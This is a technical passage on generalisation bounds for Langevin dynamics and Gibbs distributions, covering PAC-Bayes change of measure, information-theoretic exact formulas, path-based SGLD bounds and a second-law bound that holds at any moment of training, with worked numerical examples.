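Some generalisation bounds use the log-ratio of the densities at w instead of its average, the KL divergence. *Leveraging PAC-Bayes Theory and Gibbs Distributions for Generalization Bounds with Complexity Measures* (Viallard, Emonet and colleagues, 2024) traces such bounds to Catoni's monograph and a 2007 paper by Blanchard and Fleuret.

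### The proof by change of measure

Weights that depend on the data are hard to analyse, so the proof converts a statement about them into one about weights drawn from the prior, which are easy to analyse. This conversion introduces the KL divergence into the bound.

Take any function F(w, S) of the weights and the training set S. The free-energy identity from the first section holds with F in place of −βL̂. Dropping its last term, which is never negative, leaves

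$$\mathbb{E}_{w\sim\rho}[F(w,S)]-\mathrm{KL}(\rho\,\|\,\pi)\le\ln\mathbb{E}_{w\sim\pi}\left[e^{F(w,S)}\right]$$

for every ρ at once. Only the prior appears on the right. Let M be the average of the expectation on the right over training sets. Because the prior does not depend on S, one can compute M by fixing w first and averaging over S, and for fixed w the training error is an ordinary average of independent terms. Markov's inequality says that a non-negative random quantity exceeds 1/δ times its mean with probability at most δ. With probability at least 1 − δ, therefore,

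$$\mathbb{E}_{w\sim\rho}[F(w,S)]\le\mathrm{KL}(\rho\,\|\,\pi)+\ln\frac{M}{\delta}.$$

Maurer and colleagues obtain the single-draw form by applying Markov's inequality to exp(F)·π(w)/ρ(w), with S and w both random. Averaging over w drawn from ρ cancels ρ(w), so the mean is again M.

The remaining choice is F. Maurer and colleagues use F = nκ(p(w), q(w)), where

$$\kappa(p,q)=p\ln\frac pq+(1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-q}$$

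is the KL divergence between two biased coins that land heads with probabilities p and q. For this choice M is at most 2√n. Since κ(p, q) is at least 2(p − q)², the square-root bounds above follow.

Keeping κ instead of this approximation tightens the bound most when the training error is small. If every draw from ρ fits the training set perfectly, κ(0, q) = −ln(1 − q), and the average true error is at most 1 − exp(−(KL + 10.7)/n) in the running example. For a divergence of 500 nats, this bound is 1.0%, compared with 7.1% from the square-root form.

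### Why the Gibbs distribution minimises the bound

A simpler choice, F = λ(L − L̂) for a fixed number λ, shows where the Gibbs distribution comes in. If the loss lies in [0,1], Hoeffding's lemma, a standard inequality for bounded variables, gives M ≤ exp(λ²/(8n)), and the bound becomes

$$\mathbb{E}_\rho[L]\le\mathbb{E}_\rho[\hat L]+\frac{\mathrm{KL}(\rho\,\|\,\pi)}{\lambda}+\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{\lambda}+\frac{\lambda}{8n}.$$

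Only the first two terms on the right depend on ρ. By the free-energy identity, at β = λ their sum equals (KL(ρ‖G_β) − ln Z_β)/β, which is uniquely minimised when ρ is the Gibbs distribution G_β. Once Langevin training has mixed, it therefore samples from the distribution that gives the tightest bound. *Equivalence Between Nested Gibbs Measures and Log-Linear Combinations of Gibbs Measures* (Bermudez, Perlaza and Esnaola, 2026) states this minimisation principle for general objective functions and adds that for a negative temperature the same formula gives the unique maximiser.

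Xu and Raginsky (2017), in *Information-theoretic analysis of generalization capability of learning algorithms*, derived the Gibbs distribution from another penalty, the mutual information between the weights and the training set. They added this penalty, divided by β, to the training loss. Because mutual information depends on the unknown data distribution, they replaced it with an upper bound, the average KL divergence from a fixed distribution to the distribution of the weights given the training set. The Gibbs distribution minimises the resulting objective.

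The number λ must not depend on the data. Harel and colleagues optimise over λ, which gives the square-root bound with ln(1/δ) in place of ln(2√n/δ). Strictly, this optimisation requires a bound on the divergence that holds for every training set. The difference between the two terms is small in any case, 4.6 nats instead of 10.7.

### Cancelling the partition function

To use a PAC-Bayes bound, one needs KL(G‖π), which contains the partition function Z, and nobody can compute Z directly for a network. Harel and colleagues avoid it by adding the divergence in the opposite direction:

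$$\begin{aligned}
\mathrm{KL}(G_\beta\,\|\,\pi)&=-\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{G}[\hat L]-\ln Z_\beta,\\
\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,G_\beta)&=\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\hat L]+\ln Z_\beta,\\
\mathrm{KL}(G_\beta\,\|\,\pi)+\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,G_\beta)&=\beta\left(\mathbb{E}_\pi[\hat L]-\mathbb{E}_G[\hat L]\right).
\end{aligned}$$

In the three-setting model from the first section, with β = 20, the two divergences are 0.81 and 2.49 nats. Their sum, 3.30, equals 20 × (0.21 − 0.045).

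The reverse divergence is never negative, so KL(G‖π) is at most β times the drop in mean training loss from the prior to the Gibbs distribution. If the training loss is never negative either, KL(G‖π) is at most β times the mean loss under the prior. The gap is then at most

$$\mathbb{E}_{G}[\Delta(w)]\le\sqrt{\frac{\beta\,\mathbb{E}_\pi[\hat L]+\ln(2\sqrt n/\delta)}{2n}},$$

which is of order √(β/n). The number of weights has dropped out. Harel and colleagues note that under standard initialisation schemes the mean loss of an untrained network is of order one. With ten classes and the cross-entropy loss (the negative log-probability of the correct class), it is about 2.3.

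The loss L̂ that defines the Gibbs distribution need not be the loss in Δ. Training can use cross-entropy, which is unbounded, while the bound applies to the error rate.

For a single draw, the log-ratio at w is −βL̂(w) − ln Z, and Viallard and colleagues remove the partition function with one extra sample. Draw w′ from the prior. By Markov's inequality, exp(−βL̂(w′)) exceeds its mean Z by a factor of 2/δ with probability at most δ/2. Otherwise −ln Z is at most βL̂(w′) + ln(2/δ). Combining this with the single-draw bound, and giving each the failure probability δ/2, yields

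$$\Delta(w)\le\sqrt{\frac{\beta\left(\hat L(w')-\hat L(w)\right)+\ln(8\sqrt n/\delta^2)}{2n}}.$$

Computing the bound requires the training losses of one untrained network and one trained network. If these are 2.3 and 0.3, with β = 500, n = 50,000 and δ = 0.01, the bound is 0.10.

### An exact formula for the average gap

The same cancellation, with a different reference distribution, turns the inequality into an equality. Let G_S be the Gibbs distribution for training set S, and let Ḡ be its average over training sets, which is the distribution of the weights for someone who does not know S. Aminian, Bu and colleagues (2021), in *Characterizing the Generalization Error of Gibbs Algorithm with Symmetrized KL information*, consider two quantities:

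$$I=\mathbb{E}_S\,\mathrm{KL}(G_S\,\|\,\bar G),\qquad \Lambda=\mathbb{E}_S\,\mathrm{KL}(\bar G\,\|\,G_S).$$

The first is the mutual information between the weights and the training set. The second is the lautum information ("mutual" spelled backwards), which reverses the order of the two distributions in the KL divergence.

Add them and write out the logarithm of G_S as ln π − βL̂ − ln Z. The terms in ln π and ln Ḡ vanish on averaging over S, because the average of G_S is Ḡ. The partition function cancels as before. What remains is β times the difference between two training losses on S: the loss of weights drawn from Ḡ, which are independent of S, and the loss of weights drawn from G_S. For independent weights, S is new data, so their average loss equals the average true loss. Hence

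$$\mathbb{E}[L-\hat L]=\frac{I+\Lambda}{\beta},$$

where the expectation covers both the training set and the weights.

The formula holds only if training and testing use the same loss, but the loss can be unbounded and the examples can be dependent. The average gap of a Gibbs distribution is never negative, because neither I nor Λ can be negative.

Aminian and colleagues work out one case completely: estimating the mean of a random vector from n samples with squared loss and a Gaussian prior. In one dimension, with a data variance and prior variance of 1, their result simplifies to

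$$\mathbb{E}[L-\hat L]=\frac{4\beta}{n(2\beta+1)}.$$

For n = 100, the gap is 0.010 at β = 0.5 and 0.018 at β = 5, and it levels off at 0.020 as β goes to infinity. At high temperature, the gap grows in proportion to β. At low temperature, the weights settle on the best fit to the sample, so further cooling barely changes the gap.

*Information-theoretic Characterizations of Generalization Error for the Gibbs Algorithm* (Aminian, Bu and colleagues, 2022) extends the low-temperature analysis to losses with a single minimum and an invertible Hessian, where the Gibbs distribution becomes a narrow Gaussian. Neural networks usually have singular Hessians, the case that singular learning theory covers.

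### From √(β/n) to β/n

The exact formula does not by itself give a number, because I and Λ depend on the unknown data source. Xu and Raginsky supply the missing inequality. By a change of measure between dependent and independent pairs of weights and data, they prove that for a loss in [0,1] and independent examples, any learning algorithm satisfies

$$\left|\mathbb{E}[L-\hat L]\right|\le\sqrt{\frac{I}{2n}}.$$

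The bound is zero if the weights are independent of the data. It can be useless for an algorithm without noise, because I is infinite when continuous weights are a deterministic function of continuous data, as *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Generalization Theory* (2024) points out.

For the Gibbs distribution, I is at most I + Λ, which equals β times the gap. Writing g for the average gap, Aminian and colleagues obtain

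$$g\le\sqrt{\frac{\beta g}{2n}}\quad\Longrightarrow\quad g\le\frac{\beta}{2n}.$$

The gap appears on both sides, and solving for it removes the square root. If Λ is at least C times I, the bound improves by a factor of 1 + C. When the weights equal a function of the data plus Gaussian noise of fixed covariance, as in the mean-estimation example, Λ is at least I, so C = 1 and the bound halves.

The bound β/(2n) applies to the gap averaged over training sets, so the gap for a particular training set could be larger. Aminian and colleagues (2022) also give a version that holds with high probability. It uses the Gibbs distribution of the true loss as its PAC-Bayes prior. Nobody can sample from that distribution, but it does not appear in the final bound.

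The table compares the bounds for n = 50,000. They hold with 99% probability over the training set, except those in the second column. The last two columns use a mean loss under the prior of 0.9, the error rate of guessing uniformly among ten classes, or 2.3, the cross-entropy of the same guess.

| β | Average gap, β/(2n) | High-probability version of β/(2n) | Square-root bound, training loss in [0,1] | Square-root bound, cross-entropy training |
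|---|---|---|---|---|
| n/100 = 500 | 0.005 | 0.021 | 0.068 | 0.11 |
| n/10 = 5,000 | 0.05 | 0.084 | 0.21 | 0.34 |
| n = 50,000 | 0.5 | 0.59 | 0.67 | 1.07 |

At β = n/100, the faster rate tightens the bound by more than a factor of ten on average. At β = n, the temperature of the ordinary Bayesian posterior, even the best bound in the table allows a network with zero training error to misclassify half of all new images. The last column matters most in practice, because people usually train classifiers on cross-entropy but care about their error rate.

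### Other routes to the same rate

A learning algorithm is stable if changing one training example barely changes its output, and the Gibbs distribution is stable at high temperature. Replacing one example changes an average loss in [0,1] by at most 1/n, so exp(−βL̂) and Z each change by a factor of at most e^(β/n) in either direction. The probability of any set of weights therefore changes by a factor of at most e^(2β/n), which is 1.02 at β = n/100 and 7.4 at β = n. This property is differential privacy, which was developed to protect personal data. Aminian and colleagues note that combining it with Xu and Raginsky's inequality gives only a √(β/n) bound on the generalisation gap.

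A direct stability argument recovers the faster rate. The average gap equals the average increase in the loss on a training example when a fresh example replaces it in the training set. For a loss in [0,1], the largest shift this replacement can cause in the mean loss is tanh(β/(2n)), which is slightly below β/(2n) at small β and never exceeds 1.

*Distribution-Dependent Analysis of Gibbs-ERM Principle* (Kuzborskij, Cesa-Bianchi and Szepesvári, 2019) gives a bound that depends on the problem instead of the worst case. The bound is 4σ²β/n, where σ measures how widely the loss on one example varies between draws from the Gibbs distribution. For a loss in [0,1], σ can be as large as 1/2, which makes the bound β/n, twice as large as the one above. If σ is 0.1, the bound is 0.04 at β = n. However, the same σ has to hold for every training set, and a single run is not enough to establish that.

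*The Method of Gaps* (2024) extends exact formulas to arbitrary learning algorithms, with the Gibbs distribution as a reference. One formula of this kind follows from the free-energy identity. If an algorithm draws weights from ρ_S, and ρ̄ is the average of ρ_S over training sets, then for any β

$$\beta\,\mathbb{E}[L-\hat L]=\mathbb{E}_S\big[\mathrm{KL}(\bar\rho\,\|\,G_S)-\mathrm{KL}(\bar\rho\,\|\,\pi)-\mathrm{KL}(\rho_S\,\|\,G_S)+\mathrm{KL}(\rho_S\,\|\,\pi)\big].$$

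If ρ_S is the Gibbs distribution itself, this reduces to I + Λ.

The paper has a second family of formulas, which compare distributions over data instead of weights. These needed a correction in October 2026. Perlaza (2026), in *Corrections to "The Method of Gaps"*, gives a counterexample to a lemma they rely on. According to the lemma, all training examples have the same conditional distribution given the learned model. In the counterexample, there are two training examples and the model records which of them was positive, so their conditional distributions given the model differ.

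The lemma holds for a Gibbs distribution on the ordinary training loss, because reordering the examples does not change that loss. It may not hold if the loss weights some examples more than others. Perlaza corrects the formulas by replacing each example's distribution with the average of the distributions of all the examples. The derivation of (I + Λ)/β does not use the lemma.

### Why these bounds fail at low temperature

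The bound β/(2n) depends on the data only through their number, n. The square-root bound also depends on the mean loss under the prior, but an untrained network does about equally badly on true and random labels. Both bounds are therefore about the same for true labels as for random ones, which limits how tight they can be.

Suppose that ten-class images have random labels. Every classifier then has a true error of 0.9, so the gap is 0.9 minus the training error. Since β/(2n) bounds this gap, a Gibbs distribution for the error rate has an average training error of at least 0.9 − β/(2n) on such data, whatever the architecture. At β = n/10, this lower limit is 0.85. The distribution can fit random labels perfectly only if β is at least 1.8n, which makes the bound at least 0.9. The bound does not depend on the labels, so at these values of β it is also at least 0.9 for the true labels, where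 it is vacuous even if the network does well on new images.

Better constants cannot avoid this, because a bound that ignores the labels, like one that only counts weights, must also cover the gap on random labels. It therefore becomes vacuous at the temperature where the network starts to fit noise. Maurer and colleagues trained networks with SGLD on 8,000 images in two classes. At β = 64,000, or 8n, the training error on random labels had fallen to about 0.1, so the gap was about 0.4. A bound that ignores the labels must then be at least about 0.4 for the true labels too, while guessing has an error of 0.5.

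A simplified model of binary classification shows where the argument loses information. Suppose that there are n = 50,000 training examples and that every weight setting either fits all the training labels or gets half of them wrong. Suppose also that the prior gives probability 2⁻ⁿ to weights that fit random labels, as it would if it were spread evenly over all possible labellings, and e⁻²⁰⁰ to weights that fit the true labels, because it favours simple patterns. The Gibbs distribution puts most of its probability on the perfect fits once β/2 exceeds the logarithm of one over their prior probability. This threshold is β = 400 for the true labels and about 69,000, or 1.4n, for random labels.

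At β = 100,000, or 2n, it fits both:

| | True labels | Random labels |
|---|---|---|
| KL(G‖π) | 200 | 34,657 |
| KL(π‖G) | 49,800 | 15,343 |
| Sum, β × drop in mean loss | 50,000 | 50,000 |
| Bound on true error from KL(G‖π) | 0.4% | 50.01% |
| Bound on true error from the sum | 63% | 63% |

The PAC-Bayes theorem works well in both cases. It certifies the network trained on true labels, and its bound for the network trained on random labels is just above that network's actual error of 50%. The problem comes from replacing KL(G‖π) with the sum of the two divergences to cancel the partition function. Keeping the training loss in the symmetric identity doesn't help either, because the sum then penalises the network that has learned something. At β = 5,000, the Gibbs distribution fits the true labels but not the random ones, so the sum is 2,500 nats for the true labels and practically zero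 for the random ones.

A bound that works at low temperature therefore needs an estimate of KL(G‖π) itself. Maurer and colleagues compute this estimate from training losses at a range of higher temperatures.

A better proof would not remove all of the failure at low temperature. Zhu, Ohannessian and Srebro (2026), in *Overfitting and Generalizing with (PAC) Bayesian Prediction in Noisy Binary Classification*, study a rule that minimises n times the entropy of the training error plus λ times the KL divergence from the prior. Its solution is a Gibbs distribution in the training error, with β of order n/λ. Suppose some distribution close to the prior has a true error of 10%, because a tenth of the labels are noise. They prove that, for λ = 1, there are priors and data sources for which the rule's error approaches 28%, however large the sample. For the error to reach 10% in every such case, λ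 must grow with n, so β must grow more slowly than n.

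## Bounding the gap at any moment of training

The bounds for a Gibbs distribution apply only to a run that has mixed, but PAC-Bayes bounds hold for any distribution over weights, including p_t, the distribution of the weights at training time t. Because p_t has no formula, nobody can compute its KL divergence from the prior directly. For several years theorists bounded this divergence by adding up how much each training step could reveal about the data, and the total usually grew with the length of the run. In 2025 Harel and colleagues used a version of the second law of thermodynamics to derive a bound that does not grow with the length of the run.

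### Adding up the steps

Given the weights w_k and the minibatch, the next weights in SGLD are Gaussian, with mean w_k − ηg_k and variance 2η/β in every direction. Imagine a reference run that has the same noise but uses some other vector r_k in place of the gradient. The KL divergence between two Gaussians of equal variance is the squared distance between their means divided by twice the variance, so the step contributes

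$$\frac{\eta^2\|g_k-r_k\|^2}{2\cdot 2\eta/\beta}=\frac{\beta\eta}{4}\,\|g_k-r_k\|^2$$

nats. The divergence between the two whole paths is the sum of these contributions, averaged over the training run. The divergence between the final weights is no larger, because throwing away the earlier weights cannot make the two runs easier to tell apart.

If the reference never uses the data, its final distribution can serve as a PAC-Bayes prior. The simplest choice is r_k = 0, which makes the reference a random walk. Suppose that n = 50,000, B = 100, η = 0.01 and β = 500, and that the minibatch gradients have an average squared norm of 1.1. Each step then adds 1.4 nats to the KL term, and a pass through the data adds about 690. The bound √(KL/(2n)) on the average gap is 0.08 after one pass, 0.26 after ten and 0.83 after a hundred.

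Mou, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Generalization Bounds of SGLD for Non-convex Learning*, proved a PAC-Bayes bound of this type, with the actual gradient norms along the path. They also gave a second bound, based on stability, which compares runs on two datasets that differ in one example. If no example's gradient ever has norm above L, a limit called the Lipschitz constant, the average gap is at most of order

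$$\frac1n\left(k_0+L\sqrt{\beta\sum_{k>k_0}\eta_k}\right),$$

where k₀ is the first step at which ηβL² falls below 1.

The noise matters because of what Mou and colleagues call "fence-sitting". A noiseless run that passes close to a ridge between two valleys can end up in either, and changing one training example may decide which. With Gaussian noise the run crosses at random, so changing the example only shifts the odds slightly. For this to work, the noise in each step must be at least roughly as large as the displacement from the gradient, which gives the condition on ηβL². With L = 1, the condition requires a step size below 0.002 at β = 500 and below 0.00002 at β = 50,000.

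The stability bound shrinks faster with n than the PAC-Bayes bound. If the step size falls as 1/√k and β is fixed, the gap tends to zero as n grows, provided the number of steps grows more slowly than n⁴. Mou and colleagues hoped that such bounds would explain why networks generalise when trained on true labels but not on random ones. Random labels take many more steps to fit, so the bound for them is larger.

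Pensia, Jog and Loh (2018) applied the step-by-step sum to the mutual information between the data and the whole path of weights. Their bound contains the Lipschitz constant at every step. Negrea, Haghifam and colleagues (2019) point out in *Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for SGLD via Data-Dependent Estimates* that this constant is enormous or infinite for a deep network, so the bound is vacuous from the start. They also suspected that SGLD does not mix in practice, so they followed the path instead of relying on the stationary distribution.

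### Replacing gradient norms with gradient variance

Negrea and colleagues improved the sum by choosing a better reference. Most of a gradient can be predicted from other examples, and only the unpredictable part carries information about a particular example. They therefore gave the reference run all but one of the training examples and the list of which examples went into each minibatch, and it uses these to predict each gradient step.

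When the left-out example is not in the minibatch, the forecast is perfect and the step leaks nothing. This is the case for 499 steps out of 500 when B = 100 and n = 50,000. When the example is in the minibatch, the forecast is wrong by 1/B times the difference between its gradient and the average gradient of the others. Averaging over the choice of left-out example gives, for a loss in [0,1],

$$\mathbb{E}[L-\hat L]\le\sqrt{\frac{\beta}{8nB}\sum_k\eta_k\,\mathbb{E}\,\mathrm{tr}\,C_k},$$

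where tr C is the total variance of the per-example gradients at step k. (Negrea and colleagues use half the correct KL divergence per step, so their published constants are too small by a factor of √2. The formula above corrects this.)

Suppose the full gradient in the example above has squared norm 1 and tr C is 10. Minibatches of 100 then have a noise variance of 0.1, and adding this to 1 gives the squared norm of 1.1. The variance-based bound is 0.08 after ten passes and 0.25 after a hundred, about a third of the norm-based bound. The bound is much smaller for full-batch Langevin training, where each example has only 1/n of the influence on every step. After 50,000 full-batch steps, the number of steps in a hundred minibatch passes, it is 0.011 at β = 500 and 0.11 at β = n. Each full-batch step takes 500 times as much computation as a minibatch step.

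In experiments on several architectures and datasets, Negrea and colleagues found that the squared forecast errors were 100 to 10,000 times smaller than the squared gradient norms. The bound depends on the square root of the sum of these terms, so this tightens it by a factor of 10 to 100. Their estimated bounds stayed non-vacuous for many more epochs than those of Mou and colleagues. The bounds were tightest at small step sizes and high temperatures, where, as they acknowledge, SGLD has trouble reaching a low training error.

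*On Random Subset Generalization Error Bounds and the Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics* (Rodríguez-Gálvez, Bassi and colleagues, 2020) later refined the same idea using pairs of examples. A coin toss decides which example in each pair goes into the training set, and an observer tries to guess the result by watching the weights. The information a step gives about the toss depends on the difference between the two examples' gradients, multiplied by how wrong the observer's current guess is. Once the observer is certain, further steps add no information.

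Banerjee, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Stability Based Generalization Bounds for Exponential Family Langevin Dynamics*, combined a dependence on gradient differences with a 1/n rate. They also extended the method to other kinds of noise, such as noisy versions of SGD that keep only the sign of each gradient component. They report non-vacuous bounds on benchmark datasets, and these bounds, like the true gap, increase with the fraction of random labels. But their theorem needs strong noise. If Δ is the largest difference between the gradients of two examples, β can be at most 1/(4ηΔ²) for SGLD. With Δ = 1 and β = 5,000, the step size can be at most 0.00005.

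### Why the sums grow

A longer run does not necessarily know more about its data. To see why the sum grows anyway, take full-batch Langevin training in continuous time with a data-free reference, and ignore weight decay for the moment. The gradient lowers the mean training loss at the rate E‖∇L̂‖², and the noise raises it at the rate E[tr H]/β, where H is the Hessian of the training loss. Solving for the gradient term gives the accumulated leak:

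$$\frac\beta4\int_0^t\mathbb{E}\|\nabla\hat L\|^2\,ds=\frac\beta4\left(\mathbb{E}\hat L_0-\mathbb{E}\hat L_t\right)+\frac14\int_0^t\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{tr}\,H]\,ds.$$

The first term on the right comes from the fall in the loss and is at most β/4 times the initial loss. The second keeps growing even at equilibrium, because the noise pushes the weights uphill, the gradient pushes them back, and the sum counts every push back as new information about the data. With 100 directions of curvature 10, tr H is 1,000, and this term grows by 250 nats per unit of time at any temperature. At η = 0.01 and n = 60,000, it alone takes the bound on the gap past 0.5 after 12,000 steps, although the distribution of the weights may have stopped changing long before.

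Weight decay can stop the growth, because it makes the run forget. If the prior is the Gaussian with variance 1/λ that matches the weight decay, and the run starts from it, the Fokker–Planck equation and the log-Sobolev inequality for the Gaussian give

$$\frac{d}{dt}\mathrm{KL}(p_t\,\|\,\pi)\le\frac\beta2\,\mathbb{E}\|\nabla\hat L\|^2-\frac\lambda\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(p_t\,\|\,\pi).$$

The leak's coefficient rises from β/4 to β/2, but the old information now decays at the rate λ/β. Theorists call this kind of calculation the entropy flow method. The PAC-Bayes bound of Mou and colleagues has the same structure, with each step's contribution shrinking exponentially as training goes on.

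At β = 6,000 and λ = 256, information fades by a factor of e every 23 units of time, or about 2,300 steps. If tr H is 1,000 at equilibrium, the divergence levels off at no more than about β tr H/(2λ) = 11,700 nats, which for n = 60,000 bounds the gap by 0.31. This limit is finite, but computing it requires measuring gradient norms during the run, and it is vacuous when the loss has sharp curvature.

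Several authors removed the dependence on time by other means. Farghly and Rebeschini (2021) proved a time-independent stability bound for SGLD with a constant step size, using the fact that two Langevin runs on a dissipative loss converge in distribution from different starting points. However, they converge no faster than runs cross between valleys, which by Kramers's formula takes a time exponential in β. Li, Luo and Qiao (2019) and Futami and Fujisawa (2023) also obtained bounds that stay finite as training continues. Harel and colleagues report that, for a loss between 0 and C, Li, Luo and Qiao's bound contains a factor of e^(4βC) and Futami and Fujisawa's a factor of e^(8βC). At β = 5 and C = 1 these are about 5 × 10⁸ and 2 × 10¹⁷.

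Constants of this size arise when a proof relies on the speed of mixing. For a loss between 0 and C, the log-Sobolev constant of the Gibbs distribution is in general only guaranteed to be at least λe^(−βC), because the loss may have valleys separated by high ridges.

### The second law

Harel and colleagues use the fact that the KL divergence from p_t to a stationary distribution never increases, and ignore how fast it falls. For Langevin dynamics this follows from the Fokker–Planck equation, as already shown, but it holds for any time-invariant Markov process, meaning one whose next state depends only on the present state, under rules that don't change over time.

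To prove it, we run the process for one step from two starting distributions, p_t and the stationary distribution G, and compare the joint distributions of the present and next weights. Both runs use the same rule to get from the present weights to the next, so the joint distributions differ only through the present weights, and their KL divergence is exactly KL(p_t‖G). Discarding the present weights cannot increase the divergence, and the divergence that remains is KL(p_{t+1}‖G) because one step leaves G unchanged.

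Harel and colleagues take this generalised second law from the information theorist Thomas Cover. If the stationary distribution is uniform, the divergence is a constant minus the entropy, so the law reduces to the familiar statement that entropy never falls.

The bound on KL(p_t‖π) follows from the free-energy identity that the first section gave for any distribution over weights. For p_t it reads

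$$\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{p_t}[\hat L]+\mathrm{KL}(p_t\,\|\,\pi)=-\ln Z_\beta+\mathrm{KL}(p_t\,\|\,G_\beta).$$

The partition function is fixed and the last term never rises, so the left-hand side never rises either. If the run starts from the prior, the left-hand side starts at βL₀, where L₀ is the mean training loss of a freshly initialised network. At every later time, therefore,

$$\mathrm{KL}(p_t\,\|\,\pi)\le\beta\left(L_0-\mathbb{E}_{p_t}[\hat L]\right)\le\beta L_0.$$

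Training can move the distribution away from the prior only by lowering the mean training loss, by at least 1/β for each nat of divergence. Since a divergence is never negative, the mean training loss never rises above its initial value. Harel and colleagues reach the same result by a different proof, which uses the symmetric-KL identity to cancel the partition function.

Putting this into the PAC-Bayes bound gives their main result for Langevin dynamics. With probability at least 1 − δ over the training set,

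$$\mathbb{E}_{w\sim p_t}[\Delta(w)]\le\sqrt{\frac{\beta L_0+\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

at any time t, where Δ is the gap in the error rate. The length of the run, the number of weights, the gradients and the mixing time do not appear. In the double well at β = 50,000, a run would need 10²²¹ steps to cross between valleys, but the bound holds from the first moment.

### The constants, with numbers

Harel and colleagues have n in their abstract but 2n in their corollary for Langevin dynamics. The derivation above supports 2n. The bound with n is also valid but larger by a factor of √2.

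This example uses two classes, 60,000 training examples, δ = 0.05 and the cross-entropy loss. An untrained network that gives both classes equal probability has L₀ = ln 2 = 0.693. The last column of the table uses the tighter coin-flip form of the PAC-Bayes bound, with the term ln(2√n/δ). It assumes a run whose networks all fit the training set perfectly.

| β | Bound on the gap | Bound on the true error at zero training error |
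|---|---|---|
| n/100 = 600 | 0.06 | 0.7% |
| n/10 = 6,000 | 0.19 | 6.7% |
| n = 60,000 | 0.59 | 50% |

At β = n, the bound on the gap is vacuous because it exceeds 0.5, the error of guessing. Even with perfect training accuracy, the tighter form guarantees only 50% accuracy, because its limit on the true error at this β is about 1 − exp(−L₀). If the untrained network guesses uniformly among K classes, L₀ is ln K and the limit is 1 − 1/K, the error of guessing. The theorem can therefore give a useful guarantee for cross-entropy training from a uniform guess only when β is below n.

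The path-based sums can give a tighter bound early in training. In full-batch training, the accumulated leak is a quarter of β times the fall in the loss, plus a quarter of the time integral of tr H. The second-law bound is β times the fall in the loss. With β = 6,000, tr H = 1,000 and a loss that has fallen from 0.693 to nearly zero, the path-based sum is smaller for the first 12.5 units of time, or 1,250 steps at η = 0.01. After that, the second-law bound is smaller.

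A second advantage of the path-based bounds is that they depend on measured gradients, so they can differ between true and random labels. The term βL₀ is the same for both, so the bound containing it fails at low temperature for the reason given in the previous section. Maurer and colleagues obtain a sharper bound from training errors at higher temperatures, but only for runs that closely approximate the Gibbs distribution.

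The bound holds at any time t, but it concerns the average gap over many runs stopped at t, not the best or worst moment of one run. It does not cover stopping when a particular run first reaches a low training loss, because the weights are then no longer drawn from p_t. Harel and colleagues contrast their bound with earlier work by Dupuis and others that covers all moments of a run at once. Those earlier bounds must grow with time, because a longer run has more chances to pass through weights with a large gap.

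The version for a single trained network replaces L₀ with the largest training loss that an initial network can have. If the loss lies in [0,1], this loosens the bound only slightly, and at β = 6,000 the bound is 0.22. With cross-entropy and Gaussian initial weights, the largest loss is infinite, and so is the bound, unless one caps the loss used in training.

### The conditions

The proof assumes that the initial weights are drawn from the prior set by the weight decay or the walls. For Gaussian initial weights of variance 1/λ, the weight-decay coefficient has to be λ/β. Otherwise the initial divergence KL(p₀‖π) adds to βL₀, and it grows with the number of mismatched weights. If the initial variance is half the prior variance, each weight adds 0.097 nats, which comes to 159,000 nats for the 1.65 million weights of the CIFAR-10 network, far more than n. A mismatch confined to a final layer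 of 2,570 weights would add only 248 nats. Weights that all start at exactly zero, as biases often do, have an infinite divergence from a Gaussian prior, so they would need a random start as well.

The bound also holds, with the current β, when the temperature changes during training, provided that the temperature only falls and the weight decay λ/β falls with it. Dividing the left-hand side of the free-energy identity by β gives the mean loss plus KL(p_t‖π)/β, which Langevin dynamics lowers at any fixed β and which also falls when β rises. A step-size schedule does not matter in continuous time, because it only changes how fast the run moves along the same path.

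The bound requires training to have a known stationary distribution, but it need not be the Gibbs distribution. For a run in a box with noise variance proportional to L̂ + α, Harel and colleagues show that (β + 1)ln(1 + L̂/α) replaces βL̂ in the bound. With β = 6,000, α = 0.1 and an initial loss of 0.693, this term is about 12,400 nats, compared with 4,160 for constant noise at the same β. A fairer comparison is with constant noise at β = 60,000, which is as weak as the varying noise becomes near a perfect fit. The term is then 41,600 nats, so by this comparison noise that weakens as the loss falls gives a better bound.

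Plain SGD is harder, because its limiting distribution can have an infinite divergence from the prior, as in the diagonal linear networks described earlier.

Real algorithms also take finite steps. The second law holds for discrete chains, so the argument applies unchanged to samplers that keep the Gibbs distribution exactly stationary. SGLD does not, so the theorem applies only approximately to the SGLD runs in Harel and colleagues' experiments.

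### Why the two ends are not enough

A small divergence of the weights from the prior at the start of training and at equilibrium is not enough to bound the gap at every moment in between. Harel and colleagues give a counterexample, simplified here. The labels are coin flips, and the process has three states: a and b, which are fixed classifiers, and m, which memorises the training set. The run starts in a or b with equal probability. It moves from a to m and from m to b, then stays in b.

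The weights are independent of the data at the start and at the end, when they are always b and their divergence from the starting distribution is only ln 2. But after one step, half of the runs are in m, which has a training error of zero and a true error of one half. The average gap at that step is a quarter, however many training examples there are.

The second law gives no bound here because the stationary distribution gives zero probability to a, a possible starting state. The divergence from the starting distribution to the stationary one is therefore infinite, and knowing that it cannot rise does not limit it. A Gibbs distribution with finite loss gives positive probability to everything that the prior does. The divergence from the prior to the Gibbs distribution is then finite, and it limits how far the distribution of the weights can be from the Gibbs distribution during training.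 The theorem therefore needs the KL divergence between the prior and the Gibbs distribution to be small in both directions, and the run must start from that same prior.

### Bounds without a known stationary distribution

Dupuis, Haddouche and colleagues (2025), in *Generalization Bounds for Markov Algorithms through Entropy Flow Computations*, object that it is unclear whether many algorithms have a stationary distribution, and that its formula may be intractable even if it exists. They instead extend the entropy flow method, which had been limited to Gaussian noise and a few related types of noise because it requires an equation for how the density changes over time.

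They get such an equation for any time-invariant Markov algorithm by letting the steps happen at random moments, one per unit of time on average. The number of steps taken by time t is then random, with mean t and standard deviation √t, and the density of the weights changes smoothly in time even though each step is a jump. The prior is the stationary distribution of a reference algorithm that does not use the data. For this process they derive the exact formula

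$$\frac{d}{dt}\mathrm{KL}(p_t\,\|\,\pi)=\Delta_S(t)-\mathcal{E}_\pi(t).$$

Here Δ_S measures how much a step of the real algorithm differs from a step of the reference, and ℰ_π measures how quickly the reference forgets. If the reference satisfies a modified log-Sobolev inequality with constant γ, the divergence is at most of order

$$\int_0^T e^{-\gamma(T-t)}\,\Delta_S(t)\,dt,$$

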